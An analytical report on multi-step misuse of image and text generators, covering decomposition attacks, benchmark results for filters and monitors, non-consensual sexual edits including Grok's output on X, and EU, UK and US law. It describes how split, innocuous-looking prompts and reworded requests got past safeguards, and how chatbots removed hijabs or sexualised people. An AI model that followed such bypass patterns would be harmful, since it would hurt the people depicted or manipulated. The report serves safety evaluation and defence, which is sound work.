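A record of which fragments have appeared can stay small even when the number of possible histories is huge. Twenty fragments can occur in more than a million combinations, but recording which ones have appeared takes only 20 bits. Deciding whether a new request completes something harmful can take much more computation. If harm can depend on the fragments in any way, a monitor may have to test every subset. But one test of the whole set is enough if adding a fragment can never make a harmful set harmless. This shortcut suits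 technical ingredients better than stories, because a final caption can turn a hateful sequence into a criticism of hatred.

Checking the conversation history does not distinguish the 40 lawful conversations that contain a, b, c and d from the 10 harmful ones. Someone preparing a fraud-awareness course and someone preparing a fraud might send exactly the same messages and differ only in how they use the answers. The check must again treat all 50 conversations alike, and if it refuses them, it wrongly refuses four lawful conversations for each harmful one it stops. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, that when harmful and lawful use leave indistinguishable records, stronger protection always means more wrongful blocks. To do better, a provider needs information from outside the conversation, such as who will receive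 a message or whether the person in a photograph consented.

### Whether a good output filter is enough

When a user makes successive changes to one output, such as a picture, the provider can largely rely on checking the result. The final picture breaks the rules by itself, so a filter that recognises it can block it without access to the earlier requests.

Such a filter has to respond to the image, but deployed systems seem to respond mainly to the wording of the instruction. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combined 660 safe and unsafe images with nine editing instructions each. When the instruction expressed a harmful purpose, Google's Gemini refused 87.1% of requests and OpenAI's GPT Image refused 81.6%. When the image was unsafe but the instruction was neutral, such as improving the image quality, they refused only 24.2% and 22.4%. A neutral edit usually leaves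 the unsafe content in place, so an effective output filter should have stopped many more of these requests.

Whether the original image was safe made the most difference in the sexual content category, where Gemini allowed 65.2% of edits to safe pictures and 24.4% of edits to unsafe ones. The overall figures probably make the filters look worse than they are, since the unsafe images also covered subjects such as politics, on which providers' rules are weaker. Yang and colleagues tested an older Gemini model and a small version of GPT Image. They recorded whether the systems allowed each edit but did not judge the resulting pictures.

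A filter that checks one output at a time, however good it is, cannot catch harm that lies in the combined meaning of several outputs. In an extreme case from cryptography, someone hides the digit 7 by writing a random digit, say 4, on one slip of paper and the digit that brings the total to 7, here 3, on another. (If the total passes 9, only its last digit counts.) Either slip alone is equally consistent with all ten possible secrets, so examining one slip reveals nothing about the 7. One panel of a picture story usually reveals a little more about the whole, but a filter that blocked every panel with such a faint hint of prohibited content would also block many innocent pictures.

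The filter could also receive the earlier turns, but then it would no longer be a per-request check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a change of this kind in Anthropic's safeguards against help with weapons of mass destruction, where one filter that judges each reply in the context of the conversation replaced separate input and output filters. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, about half the rate. Two is a small number, but a later version that also used the context had nearly the same rate over 569,000 attempts.

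A filter can fail to detect that acceptable parts combine into prohibited content, even when it receives all the parts together. Leng and colleagues gave existing detectors all the panels of each hateful picture story at once, and the best detector still missed about a third of the stories.

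## What tests of image generation and editing have found

Two benchmarks measure how image models handle multi-step requests. UniSAFE covers successive edits that end in one prohibited picture, which an output filter could in principle recognise. Leng and colleagues test picture stories in which no single picture is prohibited, and current safeguards almost never stop these stories.

### The same target as several kinds of task

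Lee and colleagues built UniSAFE to test whether the form of a request affects how often a model produces unsafe content. They began with descriptions of 781 prohibited pictures and 1,226 prohibited texts. They turned each picture description into four tasks, which were a single text prompt, an edit to a supplied image, a combination of two supplied images, and a four-turn editing session. They turned each text description into three tasks, with the request given as words, as a picture of words, or split between the two, for a total of 6,802 cases. Two experts reviewed every template, and a third settled disagreements.

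Because the four picture tasks share their targets, differences between them should come from the form of the request and not from its subject. The picture and text tasks have separate targets, so that comparison is looser. These are the unsafe output rates for the two commercial systems and three of the 13 open models:

| Model | Text to image | Single edit | Combining two images | Four-turn editing | Text to text |
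|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 34.8% | 31.3% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 51.6% | 43.5% | 53.9% | 36.4% |
| BAGEL (open) | 66.8% | 55.0% | not supported | 60.2% | 54.5% |
| UniWorld-V1 (open) | 59.6% | 45.5% | 28.5% | 36.0% | 49.8% |
| OmniGen2 (open) | 55.8% | 44.9% | 26.1% | 17.4% | 44.3% |

Four-turn editing raised GPT-5's rate of unsafe output by 4.9 percentage points over a single prompt and Gemini's by 9.9. All three AI judges and the human raters found an increase for both systems. But the judges differed on how much was unsafe. The strictest rated 52.3% of Gemini's text-to-text replies unsafe, and the most lenient 22.6%. The AI ratings closely matched the human ratings (0.962), but that figure comes from 20 averages, one for each combination of model and task, so it supports the ranking of the tasks better than it supports any exact percentage.

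Both systems already failed often on single prompts, and the extra turns raised their failure rates moderately. In the single prompts, Lee and colleagues placed each prohibited element in an ordinary-looking scene, because simple filters catch requests that are too explicit. The 26.4% is therefore weak evidence of how GPT-5 handles open requests for prohibited pictures.

Gemini's editing figures may be somewhat too high. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image generated the benchmark's supplied pictures, and the researchers discarded every case where it refused. That probably removed some of the subjects its own safeguards restrict most. For the text tasks, they tested a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

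In the picture tasks, both commercial systems relied entirely on blocks and never declined in words, although GPT-5 often declined in words when the output was text. The last picture in a four-turn session was itself the prohibited result, so a better filter for single pictures could lower these rates considerably.

### Why open models did better over several turns

The eight open models that could do four-turn editing all produced unsafe images less often that way than from a single prompt. Their rate averaged 37.4%, compared with 42.6% for the two commercial systems, even though the open models refused nothing.

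Lee and colleagues suspect that the open models often fail to follow complicated instructions and draw something arbitrary, which is usually harmless. The severity ratings fit this explanation, since the open models produced a smaller share of high-risk pictures than the commercial ones in the harder tasks. But poor editing cannot be the whole reason, because BAGEL and UniWorld-V1 score almost the same on a standard editing test (3.20 and 3.26) but had unsafe output rates of 60.2% and 36.0% over four turns. Carrying a change through several turns may be a separate skill that a test of single edits does not measure.

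### Sexual content is better guarded than most

Lee and colleagues also broke down the results for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and OmniGen2 by subject. The models were relatively robust on sexual and disturbing content. They did worst on one type of violent picture and on illicit or dangerous activities.

In their single-edit tests, Yang and colleagues also found that sexual content was the best guarded. OpenAI's system allowed 14.8% of edits to unsafe sexual images but 70.4% of edits to unsafe political ones. Gemini allowed 34.8% of the political edits, which suggests that the results depend heavily on what each company has chosen to restrict. Yang and colleagues think sexual content is better guarded because of years of work on nudity detection.

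*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) suggests that automated moderation may screen less closely for violence than for sexual content. It includes violent images that evaded every moderation system tested, and some hateful ones with recognisable references to hate groups. These are selected examples, so they show that such gaps exist but not how common they are.

In OpenAI's results for Images 2.5, the failure rate for violence is no longer much higher than for sexual content. With the Sunburst model, 0.64% of violent prompts would have given the user a prohibited picture, close to the rate for sexual prompts. Wrongdoing remained the weakest category, which agrees with UniSAFE. Nudity is visible in a picture, but a drawing of a device or a document may be harmful only because of what someone plans to do with it.

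### Whether models recognise their own unsafe output

A model might produce an unsafe picture because it cannot tell that the picture is unsafe, or because nothing connects that judgement to its output. To separate these possibilities, Lee and colleagues asked each model to classify its own outputs and compared the answers with those of an external judge. They call the result the self-awareness score:

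SAS = (number of outputs on which model and judge agree) / (number of outputs)

Most of the leading models scored around 60%. GPT-5 had the lowest average risk but also a low self-awareness score. The researchers conclude that some models are better at generating safe content than at judging whether content is safe.

The score is hard to interpret because it depends on how many outputs were unsafe. Suppose a model produces 100 pictures and the judge labels 40 of them unsafe. If the model calls every picture safe, it agrees with the judge on 60 and scores 60% without detecting any unsafe ones. A second model that correctly flags 20 of the unsafe pictures but wrongly flags 20 safe ones also scores 60%. Recall and the false-positive rate would distinguish the two models, and a developer would need both before using a generator to check its own work.

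### Picture stories pass almost every time

Leng and colleagues tested sets of pictures in which no single panel needs to break a rule. They screened 4,151 posts from a political board on the forum 4chan and found 64 that told a hateful story in at least two parts. They excluded nine on legal and ethical grounds and rewrote the other 55 as sequences of two to five prompts, each describing an apparently ordinary scene.

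Each story appeared in English and Chinese and in three visual styles, for a total of 330 configurations. The testers ran every configuration three times on each of five models, for 4,950 sessions. If a system refused or blocked a prompt, they sent the identical prompt once more, and counted the session as a failure if that also failed. Two annotators then judged whether each finished set conveyed a hateful message. They agreed on 95.2% of the sets, and a third annotator decided the rest.

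The last column below recalculates the rates over all 990 sessions per model, including those that failed:

| Model | Failed sessions | Hateful, of completed sets | Hateful, of all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Image | 2.2% | 80.4% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 3 Image | 5.6% | 97.9% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Image | 4.5% | 98.6% | 94.1% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 5.1% | 82.9% | 78.7% |
| GPT Image 2 | 6.2% | 99.0% | 92.9% |

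The safeguards stopped at most 6.2% of any model's sessions, an upper limit because some sessions failed from technical errors. Every model exceeded 80% on the researchers' main measure, which excludes failed sessions. Counting them puts two models slightly below 80% and makes Gemini 3.1 Image the worst performer instead of GPT Image 2, but hardly changes the overall result.

OpenAI's own test of the same generation of model produced a very different result. For Images 2.0, the ChatGPT counterpart of GPT Image 2, a prohibited picture would have reached the user for only 0.36% of hate prompts. Both results can be right, because OpenAI counts outcomes per prompt, not per set. A safety stack can therefore do very well on OpenAI's test while giving almost no protection against picture stories.

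### Does a more capable generator produce more unsafe output?

Lee and colleagues report that better models were less safe. Across four open models, they found a correlation of 0.53 between the unsafe output rate for pictures and GenEval, a test of how accurately a model draws what a prompt describes. For text, they found a correlation of 0.96 with MMMU, a set of college-level questions that combine text and images. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means no such relation.)

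Four models are too few to establish a trend. Even if the two measures were unrelated, a sample of four models would have a correlation of 0.53 or stronger, positive or negative, about 47% of the time.

The picture result also conflicts with the rates printed beside it, which give a correlation of −0.28. Those rates average different tasks for different models. Two models' rates include only single prompts, while BAGEL's includes three tasks and UniWorld-V1's includes all four. Using only single prompts for all four models gives a correlation of 0.53, so this is probably what the researchers calculated. In that case, the result would not cover editing. The printed text rates give a correlation of 0.90 instead of 0.96, which is still strong but is based on the same four models.

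Lee and colleagues also compare an open model, Show-o, with its successor. The unsafe output rate rose from 15.5% to 54.1% for text-to-text requests, but only from 60.6% to 65.8% for text-to-image requests. The developers had also replaced the underlying language model with one from the Qwen family, which did badly throughout the benchmark, so the increase may come from that component rather than from greater general ability.

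The picture stories provide better evidence, because Leng and colleagues gave the same models the same stories in two languages. These are the shares of completed sets that were hateful:

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Image | 96.9% | 64.3% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 99.0% | 66.1% |
| Gemini 3 Image | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Image | 98.7% | 98.5% |
| GPT Image 2 | 98.9% | 99.1% |

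Gemini 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 interpreted the Chinese prompts correctly but often rendered meaningless characters on signs and in speech bubbles. When the hateful message depended on that text, the finished set no longer conveyed it, so the annotators marked the set as safe. The other three models render Chinese properly, so they lack this accidental protection.

In English, all five models were about equally likely to complete a hateful story, so the apparent increase from one generation to the next comes almost entirely from better Chinese lettering. Greater capability increased harm where a missing skill had prevented it, but once a model can do everything the story needs, further improvement does little to increase the harm. Similarly, the oldest generator in TwoHamsters looked safest because it often left out half of the combination.

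Newer generators have probably passed that point. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) describes a model that follows editing instructions more reliably over several turns. Neither benchmark includes this model or Images 2.6.

OpenAI compared Images 2.5 with Images 2.0 on single prompts. With the Sunburst model, the rate of prohibited sexual pictures fell from 2.07% to 0.52%, and the rate of prohibited extremist pictures fell from 2.56% to zero. These percentages are consistent with sets of only 193 sexual prompts and 39 extremist ones, which would mean that sexual pictures fell from four to one and extremist pictures from one to none. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in any category. At least on single prompts, then, the more capable model was no less safe once its filters were in place.

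### Detecting a story from its prompts or its pictures

Leng and colleagues tested whether a provider could detect a hateful story from the accumulated prompts, while the user is still making it, or from the finished pictures. Before each new picture, the prompt monitor combines the latest prompt with all the earlier ones and uses Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small general-purpose model, to judge whether together they convey hateful intent. If so, the system blocks the request and ends the session.

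For finished sets, they compared existing detectors with two methods of their own. In the first, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite describes the story in words before giving a verdict. The second uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model they fine-tuned on 200 hateful and 200 harmless sets.

| Check | Material it receives | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | All panels joined into one image | 7.3% | 1.0% |
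| Q16 | All panels joined into one image | 34.9% | 8.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | All panels joined into one image | 51.5% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, direct verdict | Separate panels | 67.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, description first | Separate panels | 76.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, description first | All panels joined into one image | 80.2% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | Separate panels | 78.9% | 5.9% |
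| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, monitor | First picture and all prompts | 92.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, monitor | All prompts | 97.3% | 1.82% |

The dedicated safety tools did worst. Two more of them, LlavaGuard and Llama Guard 4, caught 0.0% and 1.4% of the stories, respectively. These tools mostly detect content that is visible in a picture. General-purpose models did better, and asking Gemini for a description before its classification raised its recall on joined panels from 66.7% to 80.2%. The description forces the model to work out what happens from one panel to the next.

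Fine-tuning tripled the Qwen model's recall from 25.9% but raised its false-positive rate from 0.4% to 5.9%. Some test pictures showed stories that were also in the training data. On the 25 stories that were not, the model still reached 76.7% recall with a 7.1% false-positive rate, so it had learned more than the plots it was trained on.

The monitor and the best check on pictures used the same Gemini model, so the monitor's advantage must come largely from its input. The prompts state who is in the scene and what they say, which a check on pictures has to work out from the drawings. The monitor can also act before the story is complete. Its recall was lower when the user supplied the first picture, even though it received that picture too.

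A cheaper option would be to use the image generator itself as the classifier. On 100 finished sets, Gemini 3.1 Image gave a correct verdict only 68.0% of the time, even though it had all the information needed to judge the story. This was partly because it often drew or edited a picture instead of answering.

A website where people share pictures has no access to the prompts, so it can only check finished sets. The highest recall in these tests without the prompts was about 80%.

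### From test sets to real use

Test sets written by researchers measure what happens when someone attempts a particular kind of misuse, not how many people attempt it. The 4chan posts show that hateful narratives of this type circulate, but the researchers wrote the prompts themselves and did not observe users asking image models for such stories.

The prompts also stayed fixed, while a real user could rephrase a blocked prompt or retry it more than once, so the completion rates may be too low. The monitor's recall is more likely to be too high. Someone who knew that a monitor read the whole sequence might design the sequence to get past it, but Leng and colleagues only wrote each prompt to look ordinary by itself.

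All 4,950 sessions derive from 55 stories, so there are fewer independent cases than sessions. Of the stories, 22 target Black people and only three target Muslims, which is too few to compare protection between groups.

For every hateful story, Leng and colleagues wrote a harmless one with similar characters, settings and structure. These controls make the detection results much more informative, because a detector that reacted merely to the presence of a minority group would flag both versions and get a high false-positive rate. UniSAFE has no such controls, so it cannot show whether GPT-5's lower unsafe output rate comes with more wrongful blocks.

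Harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones are harder to judge than ordinary traffic, so false-positive rates measured on them may overstate how often systems block harmless requests in ordinary use. Yang and colleagues found that Gemini blocked about 11% of harmless edits to safe pictures from risky subject areas, such as violence, compared with 3.6% on 200 everyday images from another collection. Some edits to unsafe pictures should also be allowed, such as obscuring or anonymising the sensitive part, but Gemini and OpenAI's system each refused about a fifth of these requests.

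But the matched stories are ordinary tales, so they leave out some difficult harmless cases, such as a teacher who reproduces a propaganda sequence to criticise it. The monitor's false-positive rate could be higher on such material than in the study.

The monitor that read only prompts wrongly flagged two of 110 harmless sequences, or 1.82%. With so small a sample, the true rate for similar stories could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 6.4%. That difference matters a lot when misuse is rare. If one picture-story session in 10,000 were hateful, a monitor checking a million sessions would catch about 97 of the 100 hateful ones. At the measured rate, it would also interrupt about 18,200 harmless sessions, nearly 190 for every hateful one it caught. At 0.2% it would interrupt about 2,000, and at 6.4% about 64,000. To narrow the range of plausible rates, a provider would have to run the monitor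 on a large sample of its own traffic without blocking anyone, and have people review what it flags.

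## Sexual images: rules that depend on consent, identity and age

A monitor that receives the whole conversation can still lack the facts that make a sexual image abusive. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of someone in office clothes and asks for a version in swimwear. The user may be the person in the photograph, or a former partner who wants to humiliate that person. To apply its rules correctly, the provider would have to know who the person is, how old they are and whether they agreed to the edit.

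### Facts missing from the conversation

Age comes first, because consent is irrelevant if the person is a child. A picture shows only how old someone looks. A provider can allow for mistakes in judging age by refusing sexual edits of anyone who looks younger than, for example, 25, but this also excludes pictures of many adults.

One problem with identity is telling whether the person in a picture exists, since a good generated portrait looks like a photograph. Editing in several rounds makes this harder, because from the second round on the input is itself a generated picture, although it may still show a real person's face. A check that is stricter with photographs than with generated pictures would then apply its weaker standard, unless a provenance record linked the picture to the original upload.

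The other problem is telling whether the user is the person in the picture. A provider might recognise a famous actor, but to recognise private individuals it would need a database of faces that included people who have never used its service. Even if it identified the person correctly, it would still not know whether that person was the user.

An image doesn't show whether the person in it consented, and the provider has no way to confirm a user's claim that they did. The new EU rule reproduced in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) requires explicit and informed consent to the particular image, so permission to take or post the original photograph is not enough.

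Conversation history helps only if the user gives something away, perhaps by mentioning that the person is still at school.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI prohibit

OpenAI bans sexual violence, intimate images made without consent and the sexual exploitation of children, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026). As of June 2026, its guidance also told models not to produce erotic content, except in some educational, historical, artistic and news contexts. OpenAI had planned an "adult mode" that would permit erotic conversations but postponed its launch in early spring. Legal Service India adds that OpenAI forbids changing a person's image without consent and relaxed some limits on depicting adult bodies in 2025.

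Google bans sexually explicit content, according to the same article. The clearest rule on photographs at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, dates from January 2026. That month, the social network X, which includes Grok, announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) describes a narrower promise, to stop undressing real people in places where that is illegal.

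These rules require different information:

| Rule | What a check has to know | Whether the finished picture shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Google: no sexually explicit content | How explicit the picture is | Yes |
| OpenAI: no changes to a person's image without consent | Whether the person agreed | No |
| X: no real people edited into revealing clothing, at least where illegal | How revealing the clothing is, whether the person is real, and which country's law applies | Only the clothing |

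An output filter can enforce the first rule fairly directly, but for the other two it can only use exposure as a rough substitute for the facts it lacks. OpenAI's exceptions add another unknown, the image's purpose, because a picture for an anatomy course may look the same as one made for something else.

*Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, December 2025) describes an investigation by WIRED magazine into users who had turned photographs of fully clothed women into bikini pictures with Google's and OpenAI's chatbots, often without the women's consent. A bikini picture is not sexually explicit in the usual sense, so a filter for explicit content could work perfectly and still allow one made without consent.

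Filters for explicit content are also imperfect. In October 2026, researchers still obtained nude images from OpenAI's and Google's image models, according to *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* (Kern, 2026).

### A line drawn at exposed skin

On 1 October 2026, the Guardian published a test of four chatbots by its reporter Johana Bhuiyan. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) and SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) give the details. Bhuiyan gave each chatbot an AI-generated portrait of a woman in a hijab and asked it to remove the hijab. ChatGPT and Grok did so. Gemini refused at first, then complied with a reworded request. Anthropic's Claude, which cannot edit images, said it would not make the edit even if it could.

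ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a Catholic nun's habit. Gemini removed the habit and, after the request was reworded again, the turban. But ChatGPT and Grok both refused to remove a woman's dress. Grok offered a less explicit alternative, such as changing the dress to underwear.

When asked about the difference, ChatGPT replied that removing a hijab changes a head covering, whereas removing a dress would expose the body. Grok called removing the hijab a "relatively straightforward clothing/hair change". A chatbot's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of how its safeguards work, especially where a separate filter may have made the decision. Here, though, the explanations fit what the systems did, which was to protect the parts of the body that nudity rules cover and treat everything else as styling.

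For a woman who wears a hijab in public, a realistic picture of her without it can be a serious violation. ChatGPT's own output included this point later in the exchange. The tests followed a real case in which Julien Odoul, a member of the French parliament, shared a picture on X of a Muslim woman crossing a street, altered to remove her hijab and long-sleeved dress. It is not known which software produced the picture or whether Odoul made the edit.

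Gemini first refused on the grounds that it could not alter images of real people without their permission. The rule is sensible, but the woman in the portrait did not exist. Gemini then stopped applying the rule when the wording of the request changed, although the picture was the same and there was still no consent.

The Guardian's test was small, and image models can respond differently to the same request on another day. All the portraits were generated, so the test does not show what the chatbots would do with photographs of real women. In Dawn's *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a larger test, which involved uploading photographs of women in hijabs to 25 paid image and headshot services. Twenty-two replaced the hijab with generated hair. Headshot services are meant to flatter their customers, so they may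 have treated the hijab as something to tidy away, and were probably not obeying a hostile instruction.

A rule based on exposed skin is practical because a filter can detect skin in a picture. But it allows edits that humiliate someone without undressing them, and it can block harmless pictures, as in the complaint about women in leotards leading an aerobics class. Editing out a woman's headscarf in a photograph is abusive when a stranger does it, but banning that edit would also stop her from trying out a hairstyle on her own picture.

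### The Grok images of January 2026

A lack of information about consent cannot explain the sexualised images that Grok produced on X. Use of Grok's image generator surged on 29 December 2025, after X introduced a feature that let users edit any posted image with one click. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images over the next 11 days, or 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

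The Center, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok had made in that period. An AI tool identified the sexualised ones. For children, researchers also reviewed the images by hand and counted only people who were clearly under 18. The last column below is a 95% range for sampling error, calculated from the counts:

| | Found in the sample | Estimated total | Range from sampling alone |
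|---|---|---|---|
| All sexualised images | 12,995 (65%) | 3.00 million | 2.97 to 3.03 million |
| Those that appeared to show children | 101 (0.5%) | 23,300 | 19,000 to 28,400 |

For the larger figure, the AI tool's errors matter more than sampling error. The tool had an F1 score of 95%, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged images that belong in the category. If the tool did equally well on this sample, the true total could be from about 2.7 to 3.3 million, depending on whether it mostly flagged images wrongly or missed them. The figure for children is based on only 101 images. It is more likely to be too low than too high, because the manual review removed doubtful cases but could not add any that the tool had missed.

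The definition of a sexualised image was broad. It covered any image that realistically showed a person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. The Center did not collect the prompts or the original photographs, so it could not tell how many images were made without consent, how many started from pictures that were already sexualised, or how many were generated without a source photograph. The total includes all sexualised images, so the number of abusive edits must be smaller by an unknown amount.

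Later accounts sometimes omit these limits. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. The Center called them "sexualized images", a category that includes swimwear, and its researchers took steps to avoid viewing abuse material.

A second sample supports the general scale. The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January, and Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire". The lower share is unsurprising because this sample began before the surge and the two groups used different definitions.

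These figures show that basic checks were missing, but they are not evidence about multi-step requests. They followed the launch of a one-click editing feature, and nothing in them shows that users needed a sequence of harmless-looking steps. The Center's tool recognised sexualised images from the finished pictures alone, so X could have run a similar check before posting them. Such a filter would have stopped some legitimate swimwear pictures, but X could have limited it to edits of uploaded photographs. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

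### What xAI changed and what regulators did

On 9 January, X restricted the editing feature to paying users, and on 14 January it added technical limits on using the feature to undress people in pictures. The payment requirement reduces the number of people who can misuse the feature and makes them easier to trace, but it does not involve checking any pictures.

In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported on a WIRED investigation that found dozens of sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images) of celebrities and an American politician still on Grok.com. xAI had not removed these images, but some may have dated from before January, so they do not prove that the new limits on generation had failed. In a filing for its stock market listing, xAI's owner SpaceX estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460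 million.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 12 January. At the latest update, on 14 October, the case was still open and Ofcom had not decided whether X broke the law over Grok. Ofcom had by then narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. It had also found that unverified accounts could access some age-restricted pornography. X fixed this fault, which Ofcom said was not directly related to the Grok reports.

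The European Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act was also undecided in early December. The Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. X has published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as low risk. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X was required to include it. If the Commission accepts X's narrower reading, a platform could add an image generator without having to examine what users might make with it.

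### Legal duties in the EU, the UK and the US

The EU has gone furthest in regulating the generator itself. A ban on "nudification" took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). According to the text that Jarovsky reproduces, it covers realistic material that, without an identifiable person's consent, shows their intimate parts or shows them in sexually explicit activities. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

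A provider can break the law without intending its product for this use if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. A company that uses someone else's system breaks the ban only if it does so to make the prohibited material.

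This test applies to what the system produces, so it doesn't matter that each request looked acceptable. If researchers report a sequence that repeatedly yields prohibited pictures, the provider can hardly call the result unforeseeable. It is less clear how much skill or persistence a user may need before an outcome stops being "reproducible". The Commission's guidelines are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

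For images of adults, the ban exempts changes that do not increase the exposure of intimate parts or alter the nature of sexual activity. When an image is edited in several rounds, it is unclear from the wording whether each edit should be compared with the previous version or with the original photograph. If the third edit exposes someone and the fourth only adjusts the lighting, the fourth picture shows no more exposure than the third, but more than the original.

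Much of what the Center counted on X would also fall outside the ban if the people shown were adults, because removing a hijab does not expose intimate parts in the legal sense, and most swimwear edits probably do not either.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so one with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €700,000.

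The UK's Online Safety Act requires services where users share content to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly once they know about it. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases can ask a court to have a site blocked. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

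The Act is poorly suited to private conversations with a chatbot. Earlier in the year, Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reported that Ofcom could investigate X but not the standalone Grok service, because the Act did not cover that form of image generation. Ofcom's power to act on the same Grok image could therefore depend on which of the two sites it appeared on. The government planned a separate ban on nudification tools, but Burton noted in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X* that it was unclear whether the ban would cover general-purpose systems like Grok.

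US federal law focuses on publication. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The UK now has a 48-hour limit too, but EU law sets no fixed deadline (Shultz, Heumann et al., 2026, *Targeted and Ignored*). Removal deadlines do not require image generators to prevent such images from being made, and they help only victims who discover the images.

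Many victims would have to search well beyond the large platforms to find the images. Shultz and colleagues looked up all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, who were depicted in such material or associated with it. The association was often indirect, as when a page placed a link to a nudification tool beside a politician's portrait. They found manipulated images still online for eight members, all women. Most of this material is on small sites, often outside the EU, while the strictest EU platform duties apply only to the largest services.

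## Manipulative text: help that becomes harmful over several turns

When a user requests an abusive photo edit, the provider at least receives a picture of the possible victim. With manipulative text, that person may appear only as "she" or "a friend" in the user's description. The user asks how to word a message, when to send it and what to do if there is no reply. A model can answer each question well even if the user never identifies the recipient or explains what they want from that person.

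### Persuading the user, or helping the user persuade someone else

Sometimes a model manipulates its own user. For example, a companion chatbot might make a lonely person feel guilty about ending a conversation. In these cases, the provider can look for the pressure in the model's replies.

In other cases, the model helps its user manipulate a third person. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) studies this problem in AI agents, models that can also store notes, schedule messages or operate other software. The paper defines "agentic relationship harm" as help from an agent that lets a user manipulate someone by exploiting that person's vulnerability or an imbalance of power, or by using persuasive techniques. The model's replies to the user may be truthful and polite throughout. The user deceives the target later, often in another app, and the target can't report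 the session because they don't know it exists.

OpenAI found a case of this kind among its own users. *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Sophia, 2026) reports that a group of ChatGPT accounts ran a dating scam aimed at Indonesian men and probably defrauded hundreds of them a month. The accounts generated promotional text and advertisements for a fake dating service, which then pressed its targets to complete tasks that required large payments. An advertisement for a fake dating service looks much like one for a genuine service.

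Manipulation often proceeds in steps. *HRGuard* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) cites psychological research in which people who had agreed to a small request became more likely to agree to a larger one. It also cites studies of romance fraud, in which offenders build trust before they ask for money. A user may therefore ask for help with one stage at a time because the manipulation itself takes weeks, not to get past a filter.

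### Why a victim and a manipulator ask similar questions

Most requests for help with messages are legitimate. Job applicants want to know how long to wait before following up, and charities time their appeals for when people are most likely to give. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend may need several drafts of an apology. Even asking how to appeal to people's feelings is normal when writing a eulogy or a fundraising letter. A model that refused to help with wording, timing and follow-up would be useless for much of the writing people do.

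The subject of a request doesn't reveal much about the user's role either. Suppose two people each ask a model to organise notes on everything their partner has said over the past month. One is documenting threats for the police, and the other is listing the partner's insecurities. A question about moving a conversation to a private app could come from someone who feels uneasy about the suggestion or from the person who made it.

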